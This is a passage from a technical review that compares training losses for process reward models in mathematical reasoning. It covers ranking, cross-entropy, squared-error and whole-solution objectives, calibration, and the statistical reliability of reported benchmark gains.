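A score of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.2 if $\kappa = 3$ and 0.1 if $\kappa = 15$. The system samples solutions in batches and stops when a cautious estimate for the leading solution is higher than an optimistic estimate for every rival. Otherwise, it cuts off the strongest rival before a weak or uncertain step and samples new continuations from there.

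On four visual reasoning benchmarks, this used 17% to 34% fewer generated tokens than always drawing 16 solutions, with slightly higher accuracy on each. Replacing the learned $\sigma$ with $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ from a standard PRM lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons and increased token use in seven. The learned $\sigma$ therefore adds information beyond the score. It didn't make the PRM clearly better at finding errors with a threshold, since the two kinds of PRM had overall F1 scores within about one point of each other.

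A much simpler correction is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $c$ and $d$, to labelled examples and replaces a probability $p$ with $\sigma(c\,\text{logit}(p)+d)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, applied it to a 26-billion-parameter judge built by their own company and found that about 100 labels were enough. On answers from a policy in training, the judge's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 when they read probabilities from the answer tokens of the same base model. The judge reached an F1 of 0.772 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, against 0.722 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, though the judge is almost four times as large.

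With a positive $c$, Platt scaling is an increasing function, so a developer could train a PRM with a ranking objective and calibrate it afterwards without changing the order of its scores. Calibration could undo a uniform distortion, such as a shift in all the logits. But Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it cannot remove the separate constant that a pairwise loss leaves in the scores for each prefix. A correction fitted to one set of problems may also fail on another. On problems that the policy mostly failed, Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated judge gave an average probability of 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct.

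## Measured comparisons of the training objectives

A PRM trained to rank produces scores on an arbitrary scale, but this drawback is manageable because developers can recalibrate the model after training. The case for a ranking loss therefore depends on whether it selects better solutions or finds more errors. Li and Li ran the most detailed comparison, and other groups have since tested the same loss, one of them on the same sampled solutions. Accuracy for the same loss differs by up to nine points between groups, which is more than most of the differences between losses within any one group.

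### PQM's main experiment

Li and Li trained their reward models on Math-Shepherd, about 440,000 solutions with hard labels from rollouts. They built every model from the same backbone, the pretrained language model DeepSeek-Math-7B-base, and added an output layer that gives each step a single number. Three policies wrote 128 solutions to every problem in MATH500 and GSM-Plus, and each solution's score was its lowest step score. The policies date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current models.

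The baselines were an ORM, a cross-entropy PRM, and PRMs trained with squared error on either the hard labels or values from Monte Carlo tree search. Li and Li got the tree-search values by training an initial PRM on half the data and then running the search on the remaining questions with another policy, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct. The tree-search PRM therefore differs from the others in its labels as well as its loss.

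The table gives best-of-128 accuracy for solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MuggleMath-13B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, in that order.

| Training objective | MATH500 | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None (one random sample) | 24.4 / 18.4 / 37.4 | 48.0 / 43.2 / 67.9 |
| ORM | 38.2 / 28.2 / 43.2 | 58.3 / 54.5 / 71.1 |
| Squared error, hard labels | 38.4 / 34.0 / 38.0 | 58.2 / 59.1 / 71.0 |
| Squared error, tree-search values | 27.0 / 26.8 / 41.4 | 49.8 / 46.3 / 70.7 |
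| Cross-entropy | 42.0 / 37.0 / 39.8 | 61.7 / 62.2 / 70.8 |
| PQM, margin 2 | 41.2 / 35.0 / 51.4 | 66.0 / 65.6 / 72.3 |
| PQM, margin 4 | 44.6 / 39.0 / 47.8 | 65.2 / 65.5 / 72.0 |

Li and Li's headline result is that Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 51.4% on MATH500 using PQM with a margin of 2, up from 39.8% with cross-entropy. This is the largest gap between PQM and cross-entropy in the table. For the other two policies, the same PQM scored lower than cross-entropy on MATH500, by 0.8 and 2.0 points. With a margin of 4, PQM scored higher than cross-entropy for all three policies, by 2.6, 2.0 and 8.0 points.

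The cross-entropy PRM also scored unusually low with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, even below the ORM. Its score fell as the number of samples per problem increased, which widened PQM's lead. PQM with a margin of 2 led it by 4.0 points at 8 samples per problem, and by more at 128.

The pattern reverses on GSM-Plus, where PQM gained 3.4 to 4.3 points for the two weaker policies but only 1.2 to 1.6 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. No single property of the policies, such as strength, explains the ranking loss's gains on both test sets.

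Li and Li also report that PQM and the cross-entropy PRM never put a question's 128 solutions in exactly the same order. Two training runs with the same loss would almost certainly never do so either, because a single swapped pair makes the orders differ.

### Sampling error and retraining

An accuracy of $p$ on 500 problems has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/500}$, which is about 2.2 points when $p$ is near 0.45. Testing two PRMs on the same problems removes some of this error from the gap between them, because both benefit from the same easy problems. Let $d$ be the share of problems on which exactly one of the two PRMs selects a correct solution. For a small gap,

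$$\text{standard error of the gap} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{500}}$$

This gives 2.0 points if $d$ is 0.2 and 2.8 points if $d$ is 0.4. Li and Li do not report $d$, but with either value, chance could easily explain the gaps of 2.0 and 2.6 points but not those of 8.0 and 11.6 points.

GSM-Plus has 2,400 problems, so an accuracy measured on it has a standard error of about one point. PQM's gains of more than three points on GSM-Plus are therefore better evidence than its similar gains on MATH500. However, GSM-Plus contains several variants of the same original problem, so the gains are less certain than they would be with 2,400 independent problems.

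These calculations account only for the choice of test problems, but retraining a PRM also changes which mistakes it makes. When Li and Li retrained PQM for their ablations, best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 changed by up to 2.6 points. At a margin of 2, it rose from 41.2% to 43.8% for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and from 35.0% to 37.4% for MuggleMath-13B. The first PQM trailed the original cross-entropy PRM in both cases, but the retrained PQM would lead it by 1.8 and 0.4 points. The ablations' slightly smaller dataset may account for part of the change. Li and Li report no repeat runs with different random seeds, although a main training run took only about six hours on eight GPUs.

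Li and Li tuned the margin on MATH500, so it is fairer to compare results at one fixed margin. PQM's average lead on MATH500 across the three policies is 4.2 points at a margin of 4 and 2.9 at a margin of 2, with most of the lead coming from Llama-3-70B-Instruct in both cases. On GSM-Plus, the average lead is 2.7 or 3.1 points depending on the margin, so the choice of margin makes little difference there.

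### Beam search, data size and backbones

Li and Li also used each PRM to guide a beam search on MATH500 with a beam size of eight.

| Search guided by | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Eurus-7b-sft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one sample) | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Cross-entropy PRM | 26.4 | 24.2 |
| PQM | 31.6 | 29.2 |

If the two searches' errors were independent, each gap would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so neither lead of about five points is conclusive alone. For Eurus-7b-sft, Li and Li tried ten combinations of margin and loss variant, and all ten beat cross-entropy, with accuracies from 24.8% to 28.8%. This makes it less likely that PQM's lead came from one lucky run. However, all ten comparisons use the same cross-entropy result, so one unusually poor baseline run could produce the whole pattern.

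The data-size test is harder to interpret than Li and Li suggest. They conclude that PQM needs less data than cross-entropy. The table shows PQM's lead over cross-entropy on MATH500 at best-of-128.

| Share of training data | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.4 | +0.2 | +5.6 |
| 50% | −0.4 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| 75% | +4.4 | +5.8 | +7.2 |
| 100% | +2.6 | +2.0 | +8.0 |

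With half the data or less, both PRMs did worse than random selection for MetaMath-Mistral-7B, and results for the other two policies were largely similar. For each share of the data, Li and Li measured 30 accuracies, covering both losses, three policies and five values of n. With half the data, 28 of the 30 were no higher than the accuracy of a single random sample. Accuracy also tended to fall as n grew. For MuggleMath-13B, the cross-entropy PRM's accuracy fell from 17.2% with 8 samples to 13.0% with 128, while a random sample was correct 18.4% of the time, so the solutions the PRM scored highest were more often wrong than the rest.

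Too little training may be the reason. With the batch settings that Li and Li list for their ablations, one pass over half the data takes about 110 updates, but their loss curves level off only after about 200. If the smaller runs made only one pass, they would have stopped long before the loss leveled off, and the results would reflect training time as much as the amount of data. The 75% row is the best evidence for PQM's efficiency, because both PRMs work there and PQM leads for every policy.

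In another test, Li and Li kept the ranking loss and changed the backbone. For MetaMath-Mistral-7B's solutions, best-of-128 accuracy ranged from 33.2% with Qwen2-Math-1.5B to 47.6% with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. This 14.4-point difference between two backbones of the same size is larger than any gap between PQM and cross-entropy in the main experiment. The small instruction-tuned model also scored higher than the main experiment's 7B backbone for all three policies. The highest accuracy in this test was 55.0%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct's solutions, with a version of DeepSeek-Math that its developers had trained further by reinforcement learning.

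Li and Li did not train cross-entropy PRMs on these other backbones. The test shows that PQM works with several backbones, but not whether it would still outperform cross-entropy on a better one.

### A second test on the same solutions

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* comes closest to replicating Li and Li's comparison. It proposes a PRM that scores each step twice, once after reading the earlier steps and once after reading the later ones. Its baselines are ordinary PRMs trained with cross-entropy, squared error or Li and Li's ranking loss at a margin of 4. The researchers trained the PRMs on about 398,000 Math-Shepherd solutions and tested them on the solutions that Li and Li had sampled. One of the three backbones was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Math model, as in Li and Li's main experiment.

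The published accuracies are averages over best-of-8 to best-of-128. The next table averages Li and Li's MATH500 results the same way, with PQM at a margin of 4. Each cell lists their result first and the later group's second.

| Policy | Cross-entropy | Squared error, hard labels | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 38.5 / 31.6 | 36.8 / 34.2 | 40.8 / 32.2 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 33.7 / 25.1 | 31.8 / 31.4 | 35.8 / 28.5 |
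| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 41.8 / 40.2 | 39.7 / 42.5 | 47.8 / 40.6 |

For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the source of the headline result, the ranking loss led cross-entropy by 6.1 points in Li and Li's experiment and by 0.3 in the later one. Squared error moved from last place in the first experiment to first place in the later one for every policy. Both groups used nearly the same data, the same candidate solutions and a similar backbone, so details such as the learning rate, batch size or random seed must have a large effect. The later paper's ranking formula also omits the term that compares the question with the incorrect steps. If the code follows the formula, a solution that is wrong from its first step contributes nothing to training.

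The good results for squared error matter because this loss makes no comparisons between steps. If a step has probability $\rho$ of being labelled "correct", both squared error and cross-entropy have their lowest expected value at a prediction of $\rho$. The two differ in how they treat confident predictions that the label contradicts. When a PRM predicts $p = 0.95$ for a step labelled "incorrect", the gradient with respect to the raw output is 0.95 for cross-entropy, but $2p^2(1-p)$, or about 0.09, for squared error applied to the sigmoid's output. The smaller gradient does less harm when the label is a rollout error, so squared error may suit noisy labels better. This could explain the second group's results, though not why Li and Li found the opposite.

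Across all three backbones, the ranking loss beat cross-entropy in 17 of 18 combinations of backbone, policy and test set. The 18 results are less independent than they look, since they come from only three pairs of trained PRMs. The averages are:

| Test set | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 29.7 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| GSM-Plus | 53.8 | 56.4 | 56.8 |

Ranking gained 2.5 points on MATH500 and 3.0 on GSM-Plus. Squared error, which doesn't compare steps with each other, gained almost as much, so most of ranking's gain may not come from those comparisons.

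The ranking loss's lead over cross-entropy was 3.9 points with the smallest backbone, Rho-Math-1B, 2.7 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 1.6 with DeepSeek-Math-7B. This would fit the argument that cross-entropy suffers most when a model has little spare capacity. However, selecting with the Rho-Math-1B PRMs was worse than taking a single random sample in 16 of 18 tests across the three losses, so the largest lead comes from PRMs with little practical use.

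Scoring each step in both directions had a larger effect than changing the loss. It raised cross-entropy's average on MATH500 from 29.7% to 35.0%. With both directions, squared error averaged 36.0% and ranking 35.4%, both within a point of cross-entropy.

On ProcessBench, the losses came in a different order again. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the backbone and scoring in the usual direction, the average F1 was 28.7 for cross-entropy, 23.8 for ranking and 21.3 for squared error. This conflicts with the earlier finding in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, where the ranking loss raised the ProcessBench score by about ten points. The threshold may explain the conflict. A cut-off of 0.5 suits a classifier, but PQM often scores correct steps slightly below 0.5 after the sigmoid, as it did in the MATH500 solution with the sign error.

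### PQM as a baseline in later work

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, tested PQM and a cross-entropy PRM as baselines for their own method, which needs no step labels. They trained both baselines on Math-Shepherd, with a margin of 2 for PQM. With a 7B Qwen backbone, the average F1 on ProcessBench was 38.1 for PQM and 27.8 for cross-entropy. With a 3B Llama backbone, it was 30.2 for PQM and 21.8 for cross-entropy.

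These PRMs differ in more than their loss. The cross-entropy PRM had a two-layer output network, PQM had a single linear layer, and their batch sizes differed. Jia and colleagues also chose PQM's threshold, 0.2, to give the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but used the cross-entropy PRM directly as a classifier. The table shows the effect by splitting the F1 scores for the 7B backbone into their two components. The first number in each cell is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM located the error, and the second is the share of correct solutions it accepted.

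| Test set | Cross-entropy | PQM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.5 / 97.4 | 39.1 / 96.4 |
| MATH | 18.5 / 96.3 | 29.3 / 87.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 6.8 / 93.8 | 17.7 / 73.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 4.2 / 91.3 | 14.8 / 71.4 |

On the three harder sets, PQM located more errors but also rejected many more correct solutions. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of errors located and the share of correct solutions accepted, so this trade-off raises F1 sharply when one share is close to zero. A stricter threshold might have given the cross-entropy PRM some of the same benefit. The two PRMs accepted about the same share of correct solutions only on GSM8K, where the cross-entropy PRM located slightly more errors. With the 3B backbone, it scored higher than PQM on both shares of GSM8K's F1.

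Cross-entropy did better on best-of-n selection. Jia and colleagues tested this on MATH500 solutions from three other policies. They generated one set themselves and took the other two from earlier work. The table gives accuracy with 8, 32 and 64 samples.

| Policy | Majority voting | Cross-entropy | PQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 / 21.0 / 22.8 | 24.6 / 30.0 / 33.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 / 28.8 |
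| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.6 / 62.2 / 63.2 | 59.0 / 65.6 / 65.4 | 58.2 / 60.6 / 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.8 / 70.2 / 70.6 | 67.2 / 69.6 / 69.6 | 69.8 / 70.6 / 70.4 |

The cross-entropy PRM averaged 53.8% and PQM 52.0%. PQM did better only for the strongest policy, where majority voting did about as well as either PRM. The evaluation differed here too, because Jia and colleagues multiplied the cross-entropy PRM's step scores but took the minimum for PQM. The product and similar rules usually give close results, so this difference probably does not explain gaps of five points.

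These results also raise a doubt about Li and Li's beam search. Jia and colleagues report 44.6% accuracy on MATH500 for a single sample from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Li and Li's table lists 17.2% for that model. Li and Li name the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct in their text, so the table may be mislabeled. If the label is right, the model performed far below its ability, perhaps because of the prompt or the way the program extracted answers, and even the PQM-guided search scored below the 44.6% that Jia and colleagues got from a single sample.

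### Linking the steps without ranking them

Part of the argument for PQM is that cross-entropy ignores the connection between successive steps. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, accept that criticism but respond to it in another way. Their PRM predicts two numbers for each step: the probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a sound derivation, and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs a flawed one. If $p_{t-1}$ is the probability that the derivation was sound before the step, then afterwards it is

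$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose Beth's solver has written 12 × 8 = 86 and the PRM scores that prefix 0.2. The next step corrects the product to 96, and the PRM predicts a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9. The new score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.91. A ranking loss that relies on first-error labels cannot train a PRM to recognise this kind of recovery.

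The training loss is still cross-entropy, applied to the linked scores. Outcome labels can also train the earlier steps, because the score after the last step depends on every break and repair before it. Gan and colleagues compare linked scores with ordinary cross-entropy, which scores each prefix separately, but not with PQM. They took step labels from a fifth of PRM800K and outcome labels from a larger dataset. In the table, the first number in each cell is best-of-n accuracy on MATH500, averaged over six policies and five values of n. The second is beam-search accuracy, averaged over MATH500 and Gaokao, another mathematics test set.

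| Scores | Step labels only | Step and outcome labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each prefix | 69.1 / 56.6 | 73.6 / 69.3 |
| Linked by break and repair | 72.0 / 59.7 | 74.4 / 72.2 |

Linking the scores helped in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to about 3 points. Adding outcome labels to the ordinary classifier helped more, by 4.5 points in best-of-n selection and almost 13 in beam search. The first-error model from *Linking Process to Outcome*, which also connects the steps, scored 72.1% in best-of-n with step labels only, about the same as break-and-repair. Li and Li's concern about independence therefore seems to have some basis, at least when labels are scarce, but developers can address it while keeping cross-entropy.

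Some of the policies here are more recent and leave a PRM less room to improve accuracy. A single sample from Qwen3-8B solves 79.2% of MATH500. The ordinary step-label classifier raised that to 79.9%, and the full break-and-repair model raised it to 83.3%. For a Qwen3-8B model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the classifier's selections were less accurate than a random sample (46.0% against 51.6%), but the same classifier with outcome labels reached 59.9%. Results for the older policies in PQM's main experiment may not carry over to models like this one.

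### The step-level results side by side

The next table compares alternative objectives with cross-entropy. A positive number means the alternative scored higher. Differences are in percentage points of accuracy, except on ProcessBench, where they are in points of F1.

| Study | Test | Difference from cross-entropy | Does only the loss vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li, margin 4 | MATH500, best-of-128, three policies | +2.6, +2.0, +8.0 | yes |
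| Li and Li, margin 2 | MATH500, best-of-128, three policies | −0.8, −2.0, +11.6 | yes |
| Li and Li, margin 4 | GSM-Plus, best-of-128, three policies | +3.5, +3.4, +1.2 | yes |
| Li and Li | MATH500, beam search, two policies | +5.2, +5.0 | yes |
| *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* | MATH500 and GSM-Plus, averages | +2.5, +3.0 | yes |
| *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* | ProcessBench | −4.9 | yes, in training |
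| *Contrastive Mutual Information* | MATH500 selection | −1.4 | same kind of labels |
| *Contrastive Mutual Information* | ProcessBench | +10.2 | same kind of labels |
| Jia and colleagues | MATH500, best-of-n, average | −1.8 | no: output layer, batch size, aggregation |
| Jia and colleagues | ProcessBench, 7B and 3B backbones | +10.3, +8.4 | no: output layer, batch size, threshold |
| Gan and colleagues, step labels only | Best-of-n and beam search | +2.9, +3.1 | no: linked scores, no ranking loss |

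Results in the table disagree most on ProcessBench, where the measured effect of the same ranking loss ranges from −4.9 to +10.3. Reporting how often each PRM locates the error at a fixed rate of accepting correct solutions could remove part of this disagreement, because neither loss would then benefit from a favorable choice of threshold. Answer selection doesn't use a threshold, and changing only the loss mostly yields gains of two to five points there, about the size of the changes Li and Li saw when they retrained PQM. Repeating the training runs for both losses would do more to settle which is better than adding test sets.

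### Losses for whole solutions

A developer can also apply a ranking loss to complete solutions, which is closer to what best-of-n selection requires. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, train a small verifier that gives each solution one score. It reads hidden states, the vectors that the policy computes internally as it writes, at the end of every step. For a question with a set $P$ of correct solutions and a set $N$ of incorrect ones, the loss is

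$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\log\!\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of solution $i$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same question. Li and Zhu chose it because it treats all correct solutions as ties. ListMLE, a standard loss for ranking whole lists, instead maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of one complete order.

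Suppose a verifier gives three correct solutions to a question the same score and an incorrect one a far lower score. The pairwise loss is then almost zero, but the ListMLE loss is still $\log 3 + \log 2 \approx 1.79$, because each order of the three correct solutions has a probability of only one in six. Training to reduce this loss would push apart the scores of equally correct solutions. PQM's loss includes a similar penalty when correct steps have equal scores, but Li and Li can use their theorem to justify ranking those steps, whereas no such theorem ranks one correct solution above another.

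The pairwise loss provides no training signal on questions whose sampled solutions are all correct or all incorrect. Li and Zhu sample 64 solutions per training question, and a policy with a 99% chance of getting each solution right would get all 64 right about 53% of the time. Cross-entropy could still be used to train on those solutions, but the model would mainly learn that the question is easy.

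In best-of-8 tests on four mathematics test sets with four sizes of Qwen3, the 2-million-parameter HSRM, which reads hidden states, matched or beat EORM, a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads the text, in 15 of 16 settings. EORM also trains with a Bradley-Terry loss, so the result is stronger evidence about the value of hidden states than about ranking. When Li and Zhu gave their own verifier only the text, its probability of scoring a correct solution above an incorrect one to the same question fell to 0.519, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a far larger classifier, outperformed HSRM on the harder test sets.

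Jia and colleagues hold the whole-solution loss fixed and change how step scores enter it. They use cross-entropy on final answers, so the PRM has to work out for itself which steps caused a failure. One of their baselines is ImplicitPRM, a method by Yuan and colleagues that scores a solution $y$ to question $x$ by

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting point, and $\beta$ is a scale factor. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so it splits into one score per step without step labels. Jia and colleagues object that a plain sum gives every step the same weight in training, including the correct steps before an error.

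Learnable credit assignment (LCA) has the PRM predict the probability $p_t$ that the prefix ending at step $t$ contains an error, then averages these probabilities with weights proportional to $e^{p_t/\alpha}$, so prefixes with higher predicted probabilities count more. With predictions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted average is 0.52 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.87 at $\alpha = 0.2$. Taking the maximum instead failed in training because the PRM learned to predict almost no errors before the final step, where the complete solution is enough to judge the answer.

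With the 7B backbone and Math-Shepherd's final-answer labels, LCA reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench and 55.2% in best-of-n selection, compared with 32.5 and 49.6% for ImplicitPRM. LCA also beat PQM on both tests, although PQM was trained with step labels. Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which may slightly inflate the F1 score, but the best-of-n result does not depend on that set. A 4B backbone trained with LCA on 30,000 PRM800K solutions, each labelled by whether human annotators had found any error, reached an F1 of 64.3.
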